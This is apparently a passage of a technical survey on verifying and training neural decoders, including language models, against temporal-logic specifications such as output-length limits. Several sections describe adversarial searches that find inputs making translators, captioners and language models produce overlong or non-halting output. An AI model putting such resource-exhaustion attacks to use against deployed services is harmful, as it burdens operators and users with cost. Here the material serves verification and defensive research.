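Most specifications concern several steps. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always" and "eventually within K steps". In signal temporal logic, a version for sequences of real numbers, each formula also has a score, which is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. These are the main rules, as Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone give them in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*:

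| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| q > c | q − c |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A at any step |
| eventually A | the largest score of A at any step |

The length specification is "eventually within K steps, the end token wins", so its score is the largest of m₁(*end*), ..., m_K(*end*). As Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradSTL*, a score of 0 does not determine whether the formula is true. For a decoder, a score of 0 means the end token tied for first at its best step.

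The rules combine. The formula "whenever the model picks *a*, it picks *b* within the next two steps" has the score

min over t of max(−mₜ(*a*), mₜ₊₁(*b*), mₜ₊₂(*b*))

The first term is positive when the model does not pick *a*.

Minimum and maximum never decrease when one of their arguments increases, so replacing each margin with its lower bound gives a lower bound on the score of the whole formula. "Not" negates a margin, so to get a lower bound on −mₜ(*a*), we use the upper bound on mₜ(*a*). We can always rewrite a formula so that "not" applies only to single conditions.

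Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the score into a ReLU network, using the fact that the smaller of x and y is half of x + y − |x − y|. They attach this network to the one that describes the system and bound the combined network's output. A positive lower bound proves the formula for every initial state. They calculate the range exactly where possible. With interval bounds, applying the minimum directly gives a tighter range. If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the direct rule gives [0, 1], whereas the ReLU version gives [−1, 1] because the interval calculation treats x + y and x − y as unrelated.

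The score can also serve as a training loss, since it has a gradient almost everywhere.

For "always", taking the minimum of the lower bounds adds no looseness beyond that of the bounds themselves. For "eventually", the combined bound can be looser, because it is positive only if a single step works for all inputs, while the formula allows different inputs to succeed at different steps. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows this distinction in its notation. It translates formulas into a logic with an "all" operator, which requires a condition to hold for every state the system can reach at a given time.

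### When inputs stop at different steps

Let each input be a number x in [0, 1], and require the output to stop within three steps. The end token loses at step 1 for every input. At steps 2 and 3 its only rival is *a*, and its margins are

m₂(*end*) = x − 0.5

m₃(*end*) = e − 0.4 − x

where e is the embedding fed back after step 2, which is 1 for *a* and 0 for *end*. Inputs above 0.5 stop at step 2. Inputs below 0.5 pick *a*, which makes the margin at step 3 equal to 0.6 − x, or at least 0.1, so they stop there. At exactly 0.5 the tokens tie at step 2, and the output stops at step 2 or step 3 depending on the tie-breaking rule.

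The specification is true, but it can't be proved for all inputs from either step alone. The lower bound on the margin is −0.5 at step 2 and −1.4 at step 3, where both tokens are candidates and e is in [0, 1]. Combining the per-step yes-or-no verdicts doesn't help either. Hosseini and colleagues write "eventually within k steps" as an "or" over the steps, and their bound-propagation method, which checks one step's condition at a time, would return "unknown" here.

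Part of the problem is that the calculation continues after the output has ended, which an absorbing end state prevents. Once the decoder picks the end token for an input, that input counts as finished at all later steps, and only unfinished inputs continue. Spieker and colleagues use such states in their model of token-by-token generation, and Clavière and colleagues use a "terminated" state for aircraft that have passed each other safely. The length specification then requires every input to be finished by step K. The end state adds almost no computation, and in the example it leaves *a* as the only token to feed back. With e = 1, the lower bound at step 3 rises from −1.4 to −0.4.

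The bound is still negative because it covers inputs above 0.5, which finished at step 2. Splitting the inputs at 0.55 solves this. For x in [0.55, 1], the margin at step 2 is at least 0.05, so they all stop there. For x in [0, 0.55], any input that continues has a margin of at least 0.05 at step 3. Splitting at 0.5 would not be enough, because the upper half would include the tie, making its lower bound at step 2 exactly 0. Repeatedly halving the unproved pieces produces five pieces in total.

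Instead of splitting, a verifier can add the condition m₂(*end*) ≤ 0 for inputs on which decoding continues. This implies that x is at most 0.5, so the margin at step 3 is at least 0.1. With many input coordinates, separate intervals usually can't express such a condition, but the mixed-integer encoding of Wang and colleagues can.

Splitting quickly requires a lot of computation. Some experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft work much like a greedy decoder. A network scores nine possible instructions to the pilot, the system picks the highest-scoring one, and this choice determines which network it uses next. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) split the possible situations for a system with only two continuous variables into 3.65 million cells, and needed 32.8 million queries to determine which instructions were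 possible in each. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used small cells only in critical regions. An image has thousands of coordinates, and halving just 30 of them produces about a billion pieces.

Splitting also cannot settle every choice, because if the choice changes within a connected set of inputs, some input in that set produces a tie. Any piece containing that input has two candidates, however small the piece is.

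The verifier can then run the rest of the calculation once with E(*a*) and once with E(*b*). In the original toy model, this proves that the output stops at the next step, which separate logit bounds over the hull of the two embeddings could not prove.

The number of branches can grow exponentially. Two candidates at each step give 1,024 branches after 10 steps and more than a million after 20, so it helps to rule out candidates early. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) could ignore five of the nine networks in a collision-avoidance system by working out which instructions could follow from a given starting situation.

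Clear margins also reduce the number of branches. Spieker and colleagues found a similar effect by following every token with a probability of at least 0.5% for one input at a time. The average number of paths per input was 64.7 for a model trained on 1% of the available data, 5.2 with 5% of the data, and 1.0 with 10%. They counted paths under sampling rather than greedy choices over a set of inputs, but a model that strongly prefers one token should leave fewer candidates in both cases.

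They could also drop unlikely paths, because their method produces an interval for a probability and can add the lost probability to its upper end. A proof about greedy decoding can't drop paths this way, since a single input that picks the omitted token may violate the specification. If there are too many branches, the verifier can merge some by taking the hull of their embeddings and hidden states. The bounds stay sound but lose some of the tightness gained by following the candidates separately.

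## Output length as a test: searching for violations and proving there are none

Wang and colleagues searched three models for inputs whose outputs were too long, violating the specification that len(x) ≤ K for every x in S. For the smallest model, they also tried to prove that no such inputs exist. The argmax complicated both the search and the proof.

### A gradient for output length

Output length is a whole number and, like the argmax, has no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a sum of the end token's margins. If the model currently stops at step k, the search minimises

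J(x) = Σ max(mₜ(*end*), −ε), summed over steps t = 1 to k

where ε is a positive constant. Each margin has a useful gradient as long as the model's token choices stay the same. The end token wins only at step k, and once its margin there falls below zero, the output continues and the search can aim for a later step.

The constant ε keeps the search from focusing on steps where the end token already loses. Suppose k is 2 and the margins are −0.5 and 0.2. Without a floor, pushing the first margin down to −3 would improve the sum by 2.5, but the output would still stop at step 2. With ε = 0.5, the first term is already at its floor, so the search can reduce the sum only by lowering the second margin.

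The temporal-logic score of the length specification is the largest margin, so its gradient usually comes from a single step. The sum J(x) has a gradient from every step whose margin is above the floor. If J(x) is below −(k − 1)ε, every margin must be negative, because a single term of zero or more would keep the sum at −(k − 1)ε or higher. The temporal-logic score is then negative too.

The decoder still feeds back real tokens during this search, so the gradient leaves out the effect of changing an earlier word. For images, the search takes a gradient step and then moves any pixel that has changed by more than δ back to the nearest allowed value.

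Sentences need another relaxation because input words are discrete too. Wang and colleagues gave each replaceable word an adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary, and used Gumbel-softmax to turn the scores into a mixture of embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, and at the end the search draws a real token from the resulting distribution. The original token starts with a score of 1 and all others with −1. In a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of only 0.02%, so the search starts from almost random words rather than close to the original sentence.

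### Results on three models

The first model translated German into English with four-layer recurrent networks and attention. Its translations of 100 test sentences had at most 75 tokens. Wang and colleagues let the search replace 30%, 50% or all of the input tokens. They first tried 10,000 random replacements per sentence, which gave a million translations at each setting. Of these, 79 were longer than 100 tokens at the 30% setting, 11 at 50% and 3 when all tokens could be replaced. The longest had 312 tokens, and the original sentence had six.

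Gradient search succeeded less often when it could change only some of the tokens. When it could change all of them, about 10% of the searches produced an output of more than 100 tokens, and one three-token input produced an output of 575. Wang and colleagues say gradient search was 1,000 times as successful as random search, but they compare a gradient search of 800 steps with a single random try. The advantage is smaller when measured by the number of sentences on which each method succeeded, since random search had three successes, which can involve at most three of the 100 sentences.

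The second model, Show-and-Tell, writes captions for photographs and was trained on captions of at most 20 words. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and the search could change each by up to 0.5, a large change. It produced a caption longer than 20 words for only one of 500 images, and that caption had 25 words. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model's strong bias towards short captions and to saturated gates in its decoder. A saturated gate is close to its highest or lowest value and barely responds to its input, so little gradient passes through it. The search may therefore have failed on the other images because its gradients were too weak, rather than because long captions were impossible.

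The third model was a small captioner for Multi-MNIST, a set of images that each show one to three handwritten digits in a row. The correct caption lists the digits from left to right. The model got 91.2% of test images right and never listed more than three digits for a training image. On 100 test images, neither random nor gradient search could lengthen any caption with pixel changes of up to 0.01. Larger changes sometimes worked. A change of up to 0.1 turned "6, 1" into "6, 1, 1", and one of up to 0.25 turned "3" into "3, 3, 5, 3".

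### The gap between tokens and embeddings

Wang and colleagues also let the translation search replace each word's embedding with any vector. Every search then led to an output of more than 500 tokens. The margin sum evidently provides a good enough gradient, and the hard part is finding real words that have the same effect as the vectors.

The embedding search, however, can use vectors that the Gumbel-softmax relaxation can't, because the relaxation allows only mixtures of real embeddings. Part of the gap may come from those vectors, so the embedding search's success doesn't show how much a search loses in going from a mixture to a single word.

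The result also shows that a relaxation can be too loose to prove a limit on output length. Every word's embedding is one of the allowed vectors, so a proof that no allowed vectors produce a long output would also cover all words. But arbitrary vectors can easily produce long outputs, so a verifier that allowed all of them could never prove a limit of 500 tokens, even if the model stayed within it for every real sentence.

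A later experiment found a much smaller gap. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the search to language models. It relaxed both the prompt and its continuation into mixtures of tokens, and lowered the end token's probability at every position. Real tokens taken from the mixtures had only a slightly worse loss than the mixtures themselves. The loss also rewarded text to which the model assigned high probability, which may have kept the search close to real language. This comparison is of loss rather than output length, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

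### The decoder as a mixed-integer program

A failed search leaves the specification undecided, so Wang and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find an input in S that keeps the end token from scoring highest for K steps, or prove that none exists.

**Inputs and layers.** Each pixel becomes a variable between its lowest and highest allowed values, and each affine layer becomes a set of linear equations. A ReLU, r = max(q, 0), needs a binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off:

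r ≥ 0

r ≥ q

r ≤ U(q) · a

r ≤ q − L(q) · (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth lines force r to equal q. If a is 0, the first and third force r to be 0. The bounds L(q) and U(q) come from interval bound propagation.

**The argmax.** Each entry dₜ(v) of the one-hot vector becomes a binary variable, and a further variable, topₜ, stands for the largest logit. With Bₜ as the largest upper bound on any logit at step t, the constraints are

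topₜ ≥ zₜ(v) for every token v

topₜ ≤ zₜ(v) + (Bₜ − L(zₜ(v))) · (1 − dₜ(v)) for every token v

Σ dₜ(v) = 1, summed over all v in V

If dₜ(v) is 1, the second line becomes topₜ ≤ zₜ(v). Together with the first line, this means v has the largest logit. If dₜ(v) is 0, the right-hand side is at least Bₜ, so the second line has no effect. This is called the big-M method, after the large constant that switches a constraint off. When two tokens tie, the constraints allow either choice, so a proof holds for any tie-breaking rule.

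In the toy step, Bₜ is 1.4. Suppose the logits of *a* and *b* are 1.4 and 0.8. Setting dₜ(*b*) to 1 would require topₜ to be at most 0.8, but the first line requires it to be at least 1.4, so the solver has to pick *a*.

The next embedding, Σ dₜ(v) E(v), is linear in the variables dₜ(v), so the program needs only one more equation per embedding coordinate. After the toy step, the solver can feed back 1.0 or 1.2 but not 1.1.

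**Unrolling and the objective.** The program repeats these constraints for K steps, with new variables and the same weights. The solver then maximises

min over t = 1 to K of −mₜ(*end*)

over all inputs in S. If the maximum is positive, some input makes the end token lose at all K steps, and the solver has found a violation. If it is negative, every input gives the end token a positive margin at some step, so the specification holds. At exactly zero, the answer depends on how the decoder breaks ties.

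Each input has its own minimum over steps, so different inputs can stop at different steps. The earlier example, where some inputs stopped at step 2 and others at step 3, therefore needs no manual splitting.

### Relaxation inside the solver

Solvers for such problems usually start with their own relaxation, letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem much easier and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. If this bound is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver sets one of the variables to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the process until it has settled every branch.

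While the variables are fractional, the program feeds back a mixture of embeddings, much as the relaxed decoder does. The linear constraints, rather than a softmax, determine which mixtures are allowed, and they can be very loose. In the toy step, the logit of *end* is always at least 1.6 below that of *a*, but the constant in its constraint is 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4. The relaxed program can therefore give *end* a weight of up to 1 − 1.6/2.4, or one third. Wider logit bounds would increase the constant and allow more weight.

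A verifier can avoid this by finding the candidate set first and fixing the variables of all other tokens at 0. Hosseini and colleagues used bounds in a similar way to fix ReLU variables for recurrent agents. The candidate set also gives tighter bounds on the next embedding than the method of Wang and colleagues, who took the minimum and maximum over the whole vocabulary.

### What the solver proved

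Wang and colleagues ran the solver only on the Multi-MNIST captioner, whose decoder used ReLUs and had 32 hidden units. The specification required that no allowed change to an image make its caption longer than the correct one. The solver had 30 minutes per image.

For small pixel changes, the verifier proved that no violation existed. As the allowed changes grew, it ran out of time more often, leaving a large share of images undecided. For the largest changes, the searches often found violations. The number of proofs is a lower bound on how many images meet the specification, and the number of images without a known violation is an upper bound.

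The encoding could not be used to answer the question that the search had left open for Show-and-Tell, because it requires linear operations and ReLUs, while the gates of Show-and-Tell's decoder use sigmoids and multiply variables together. Size is another obstacle, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens over 100 steps needs 5 million binary variables for the token choices alone.

### Worst-case length in language models

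Language model services cut outputs off at a fixed cap, so a specification that only limits length to that cap always holds. But these caps are high, and *SnowballCost* (2026) notes that some commercial services allow 128,000 tokens or more. A more useful specification requires the model to output the end token itself, well before the cap.

The input set S must also be chosen more carefully than in translation, since many requests call for a long answer. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine models on nine kinds of plain request, with output capped at 5,000 tokens. Requests that named a huge target, such as 1,200 trivia questions, were among those that most often reached the cap. A model that reaches the cap on such a request is following instructions, although it may still be expensive to run.

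Adding a reminder to be concise shortened outputs but didn't reliably keep the models below the cap, and it could hurt ordinary answers. On everyday questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average output fell from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5's average fell from 1,933 tokens to 1,365 with no loss of correctness.

Prompts found by deliberate search produce much longer outputs than ordinary prompts. Dong and colleagues tested such prompts on 13 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. For LLaMA-30B, 95% of outputs reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 12% for ordinary prompts. The effect was often weaker when sampling was more random. For StableLM, the share of outputs at the limit fell from 98% at a sampling temperature of 0.1 to 33% at 0.7.

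Reasoning models write long outputs on hard problems even without an attack. Across ten models, *ReasoningBomb* (2026) induced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,222 for simple factual questions and 12,338 for problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The attack therefore produced only 56% more tokens than the competition problems. Its average reflects only the prompts that the search found, and the true worst case may be longer.

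*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlong outputs that stay on topic and eventually stop from those in which the model loses control of stopping, often by repeating itself. The survey reports that most countermeasures aim to reduce average length in normal use, and it calls for guarantees that hold against an attacker.

### Outputs that repeat

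The long translations found in 2019 often ended with one word repeated over and over. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found the same behaviour in reasoning models on ordinary competition problems. They counted an output as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word pieces occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its outputs, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Among Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% for the smallest and 37% for the largest.

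Greedy decoding can cause loops when a model has learned only part of a task. Suppose that in the training examples, the right next step occurs with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 0.7 evenly and gives each step 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so a greedy decoder picks it every time. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on path-finding problems with these probabilities and observed such loops. Sampling at a higher temperature broke the loops, but outputs remained longer than necessary because the model still gave the right step too little probability.

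Observing a loop for long enough can prove that an output will never end. In *Non-Halting Queries*, Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) considered a greedy decoder whose next token depends only on the last w tokens. Suppose its output has b initial tokens, followed by a block of c tokens that repeats. They proved that the output never stops if and only if the repetition lasts until token b + c + w. By then, the last w tokens are identical to the w tokens the model read one block earlier, so it chooses the same next token and the block repeats forever. With w = 8,192, b = 100 and c = 5, observing 8,297 tokens is enough.

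The theorem does not apply to a recurrent network, whose hidden state can keep changing while its output repeats. One translation that Wang and colleagues published repeats the word "ICEcat" hundreds of times and then stops.

### Proofs for one prompt at a time

Under greedy decoding, running the model once shows the output length for a given prompt. With random sampling, even one prompt has many possible outputs, and recent methods bound the probability of each kind of output. *BEAVER* (2025) builds a tree of partial responses and keeps lower and upper bounds on the probability that the complete response meets a condition. It extends only partial responses with a probability above some ε. Fewer than 1/ε partial responses of any given length can be that probable, so with a maximum of N tokens the method needs fewer than N/ε runs of the model.

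For N = 5,000 and ε = 0.01, that is fewer than 500,000 runs, but the bounds may be too wide to be useful. Even if every token in a response has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole response drops below 0.01 after 459 tokens. The method would then stop extending the response, so its ending would remain unknown.

Spieker and colleagues stopped at 20 tokens. For a molecule generator with 87 million parameters, they found that, on average, at least 1.8% of the probability belonged to outputs still unfinished at that point. The true figure could be higher because their method also drops unlikely paths. Building the tree took about eight minutes per prompt on a laptop.

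## Training a model against its own bounds

Wang and colleagues tried to verify a captioner that had been trained only to write captions, with nothing to keep its bounds tight. In the doctoral thesis *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, Dathathri (2020) applied verified training to models that decode greedily. The method comes from *Scalable Neural Learning for Verifiable Consistency with Temporal Specifications*, a 2019 conference submission by Dathathri, Welbl, Dvijotham and others.

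### The training loop

One training step works as follows:

1. Take a training example and a box of inputs around it with radius ε.
2. Pass the box through the recurrent cell to get bounds on the new hidden state and on every logit.
3. Bound the softmax weights at temperature T with the corner formulas, and from them bound the average embedding.
4. Feed these bounds into the next decoding step, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the specification's last time step.
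5. Turn the logit bounds into bounds on the margins, and combine these with minimum and maximum into a lower bound ω on the specification's score.
6. Compute the ordinary loss on the unchanged example and combine it with ω.
7. Update the weights by gradient descent through the whole calculation.

The combined loss is

L = L_task − λ · min(ω, τ)

where λ sets the weight of the specification and τ is a small positive threshold. While ω is below τ, gradient descent raises it. Above τ the second term is constant, and only the ordinary loss matters. Dathathri introduced this cut-off so that the two losses would not need careful balancing.

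After training, the verifier repeats steps 1 to 5 on new examples, except that in step 3 it uses the interval rule for the one-hot vector instead of the softmax bounds. If ω is then positive, the hard decoder meets the specification for every input in the box.

Step 2 needs one rule that the earlier examples did not. Dathathri used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose cells multiply uncertain quantities together. In each coordinate, the new state is

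(1 − g) · h + g · c

where h is the old state, c is a proposed new value, and the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The standard interval rule for a product computes all four combinations of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. This can be loose. If h and c are both exactly 1 and g lies in [0.2, 0.6], the new state is 1, but adding the intervals for the two products gives [0.6, 1.4].

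Monotonicity helps here too, because the new state never falls when h or c rises. The new state is also linear in g, so its minimum over the three intervals occurs at the lower bounds of h and c and at one end of g's interval. In the example, this minimum is exactly 1. Dathathri instead used plain interval arithmetic and relied on training to keep the result tight.

### What the softmax adds, and why the threshold is positive

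In the toy model, the hard decoder's bounds provided no training signal for lowering the logit of *b*. The next table shows the lower bound on the end token's margin at the following step as the upper bound on the logit of *b* falls. The relaxed column uses T = 0.1 and the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

| Upper bound on logit of *b* | Margin bound, relaxed decoder | Margin bound, hard decoder |
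|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The relaxed bound improves steadily, with a slope of −0.42 at the top of the table, so gradient descent lowers the logit of *b*.

The relaxed bound also turns positive too early. With a threshold of 0, training would stop lowering the upper bound on *b* at about 1.11, where the proof for the hard decoder still fails. With a threshold of 0.15, it would continue to about 0.95, where that proof succeeds. The threshold therefore leaves some margin for the difference between the two decoders, although no fixed value is certain to be enough.

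### Schedules for radius, weight and temperature

Training usually starts with a box of radius 0, so all the intervals have zero width and ω is the relaxed decoder's score on the example. The radius then grows gradually, which lets the network adjust before the intervals become too wide to be useful. Dathathri found that this schedule worked best and did little harm to performance on the ordinary task. In one experiment with a simulated robot, ε rose from 0 to 0.015 over the first 70,000 training steps while λ rose linearly from 0 to 1.5.

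Image classifiers need similar schedules. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Gowal and colleagues' original method increased the radius over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Later methods shortened this phase with batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values), specially chosen initial network weights and an extra penalty. Huang and colleagues, who trained text classifiers, lowered the weight of the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.25 and gave the rest to the worst-case loss.

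Dathathri specifies only that the temperature is low and gives no schedule for it. A fixed low temperature is less of a problem here because gradually increasing the radius partly substitutes for annealing. At radius 0, nearly every decision is settled. As the box grows, the decisions with the smallest margins become unsettled first, and a low-temperature softmax has its largest gradient when a decision is just becoming unsettled. If the radius grows too fast, the bounds on rival logits overlap by much more than T, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Starting at a higher temperature should make training more tolerant of a fast-growing radius, but Dathathri did not vary the temperature in the experiments.

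### Text classifiers

Huang and colleagues had already used verified training in 2019 on text classifiers that make a single prediction. The specification required the prediction to stay the same when an attacker replaced a few characters or words.

The method needs a compact set that contains every altered sentence. For one replacement, this set is the convex hull of the embeddings of the original sentence and all its single-replacement variants. For up to δ replacements, the method moves each variant δ times as far from the original, which leaves the number of corners unchanged. The hull contains any sentence with δ replacements because that sentence is the average of δ of the moved variants.

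The table compares accuracy on unaltered text with the share of test texts that the model classified correctly in every permitted variant, found by exhaustive search. Three typos were allowed in each review and two in each news article.

| Training | Film reviews, unaltered | Film reviews, all variants | News topics, unaltered | News topics, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
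| Adversarial | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| Verified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Adversarial training means training on the most damaging variants that a search can find. On the reviews, testing with the same kind of search overstated how robust the resulting model was. The model was still right on 74.9% of the reviews under that search, but on only 25.8% when every variant was checked. The verified model was right on 73.1% under both tests.

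The gain was much smaller where the attacker had fewer options. With up to three synonym replacements per review, verified training scored 76.5% on all variants, compared with 74.6% for adversarial training. Verified training also lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points.

Checking a single review exhaustively took up to 1,436,026 runs of the model, while computing interval bounds took the equivalent of two runs. For a model trained against its own bounds, the bounds certified nearly as many reviews as the exhaustive check.

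Huang and colleagues also replaced the word embeddings with ones that place synonyms closer together. This let the bounds certify up to 33.2% more texts, even for a classifier with ordinary training. Such embeddings should also help a decoder by narrowing the hull of the next embedding. Huang and colleagues used networks with a single convolutional layer and no recurrence, and they expected the bounds to get looser with depth.

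### Captions

Dathathri's first test used the Multi-MNIST captioning task from Wang and colleagues, with the same length specification but a GRU decoder. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Largest pixel change | Training | Correct tokens on clean images | Images with a proof | Images where a search found no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Verified | 94.9% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 94.1% | 0% | 100% |
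| 0.1 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | Verified | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 75.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |

The proofs concern the hard decoder, so training with a softmax carried over to real argmax choices. The adversarially trained model may well satisfy the specification on most images, but interval bounds can't confirm it. Its lower accuracy is harder to interpret because Dathathri could not get adversarial training to work well on GRUs and used a simpler ReLU network for that row.

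Changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. No classifier could be robust to that, since the same grey image would need every label. A length limit avoids this conflict because a short caption satisfies every limit. The verified network learned to list at most one digit when an image could have changed this much, and it still captioned clean images well. The high proof rates are therefore partly due to a specification that is easy to satisfy, and they aren't evidence that verified training could protect the content of a caption equally well.

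To compare with the mixed-integer solver, Dathathri trained the same kind of ReLU network that Wang and colleagues had used. On a network with ordinary training, the solver proved the specification for 83% of images with pixel changes of up to 0.002, but for none at 0.02 within 30 minutes per image. On a network with verified training, interval bounds proved it for 99.0% of images at both sizes and for 94.3% at 0.3. The verified network's accuracy on clean images was 93.9%, compared with 96.4% for the ordinary network. The comparison changes both the network and the verifier, but interval bounds are the weaker verifier, so the improvement must come from the network.

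### A robot that has to recharge

The second test used a simulated cleaning robot in a room of 25 cells. At each step, a network scores four directions and the robot moves in the one with the highest score, so its control loop contains an argmax, as a decoder does. The specification covers ten steps and requires the robot to reach a charging cell within three more steps from any of them. Training passed the bounds through the network and a deterministic model of the robot's movement.

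All the robots, however trained, satisfied the specification from a million random starting positions. They differed in how many cells the verifier could certify as starting points:

| Training | Start within 1.0 of the cell's centre | Start within 0.01 | Start within 0.0001 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.71 |
| Extra reward for recharging | 39.1% | 83.2% | 100% | 12.76 |
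| Ordinary | 15.8% | 77.6% | 99.2% | 12.85 |

The verifier divided each starting region into 100 smaller boxes, which makes proofs easier. Even so, the proofs covered regions 67 times as wide as the ones the verified robots had trained on, which included only starts within 0.015 of a centre. In this experiment, verified training made correct behaviour provable with almost no downside, and it did not visibly change how often the robot behaved correctly.

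### A language model that must not repeat words

The third test used the model closest to an ordinary language model, though a tiny one. Dathathri trained a two-layer GRU with 64 units per layer on Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 2,500 words. Under the specification, a ten-word continuation could not contain any of the 100 most common words twice in a row. This had to hold for about 25.8 million prompts built from a template, one of which was "Our lord yielded and their king left".

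| Training | Perplexity | Prompts that led to a repetition | Time to check all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 153.6 | 17.9 million | Over 50 minutes |
| Penalty on randomly chosen prompts | 174.9 | 0 | Over 50 minutes |
| Verified | 228.9 | 0 | Under 0.4 seconds |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Verified training raised it by 49%. The simple penalty raised it by only 14%, and an exhaustive search proved that it also eliminated repetition. For this set of prompts, verified training saved 50 minutes of checking but considerably reduced the model's quality. It would be easier to justify for a set too large to search, since the computation needed for the bounds doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

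The form of the proof probably explains some of the damage. The score of "never repeat word v" at step t is max(−mₜ(v), −mₜ₊₁(v)), which has a positive lower bound only if v is certain not to be chosen at one of the two steps. The verifier can therefore prove the specification only if v is never in the candidate sets of two consecutive steps, and each set covers all 25.8 million prompts at once. A model whose continuations vary naturally with the prompt would have large, overlapping candidate sets and would fail this test even if it never repeated a word, so one way to pass is to respond less to the prompt.

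Splitting the prompts into groups, for example by their last word, would relax this requirement. Each group would need its own pair of passes, but a few hundred passes would still take far less compute than 25.8 million.

### Training that only encourages a property

Many methods train a network towards a temporal property without computing bounds. *STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to predict sequences of measurements such as traffic or air quality. Whenever a prediction breaks a temporal formula, a program finds the closest sequence that satisfies it. Suppose the values must always be at least 1, and at least one of the last three must be at most 5. The program then corrects the prediction (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5) to (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1). The loss pulls the network towards both the true sequence and the corrected one.

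In tests on six artificial data sets, this training increased the share of predictions that satisfied the formula, but the gains varied widely. For an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, the share rose from 0.84% to 75.64% on one data set and from 59.54% to 61.85% on another, where the formula described rare events. For a transformer, the share on the rare events rose only from 20.08% to 20.32%. These rates were measured on test data and don't guarantee that a model will satisfy the formula on a new input.

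Ma and colleagues can also apply the correction to the deployed network's output. This guarantees that the corrected output satisfies the formula, without needing any bounds on the network. Where one can repair a bad output, applying the correction is easier than verified training. On the rare events, the correction also cut the transformer's average error from about 8 to 2.7.

Repairing text is harder because a small edit can spoil the meaning. For output length, the repair would be to cut the output off at K tokens, even mid-sentence.

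Chevallier and colleagues formally verified their implementation of temporal-logic scores and gradients. Their proof ensures that the loss measures what the formula requires, but a network trained with that loss can still violate the formula.

### The cost in accuracy

A common objection to verified training is that it regularises networks too heavily. The worst case under interval bounds is usually worse than anything a real input can cause, so training reduces the network's accuracy to prevent outcomes that would never occur.

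Newer methods for image classifiers address this by training on less than the full worst case. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes two leading ones. SABR searches for a damaging input and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the full worst-case loss and the loss at the damaging input. The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the true worst case, and neither is the MTL-IBP average in general. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the trained network is robust, and certifying it requires a stronger verifier.

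For a classifier, that verifier usually splits the problem into cases until it can prove each one. A greedy decoder is harder to verify this way, because each undecided token choice can add branches at every later step. Full interval training reduces accuracy more, but the resulting network can be verified in two passes.

These methods have also improved less than their published results suggest. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned each method over the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, many of the reported gains shrank, especially for larger input changes. Many earlier configurations had been poorly tuned. SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered most.

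The same caution applies to Dathathri's language model results, because the perplexity of 228.9 comes from one choice of λ, τ and training schedule. A different choice might give a better model that is still provable.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Replacing interval bounds with tighter ones during training often makes the results worse. Jovanović and colleagues showed experimentally that discontinuities in the bounds can do harm. They also identified a second property that matters, sensitivity, which describes how irregularly the bounds respond when the weights change. Tighter methods tend to do worse on continuity, sensitivity or both, and attempts to improve one property often worsened another.

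*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says that interval bounds are popular in training because they behave well during optimisation, but that tighter bounds are preferred for verification after training.

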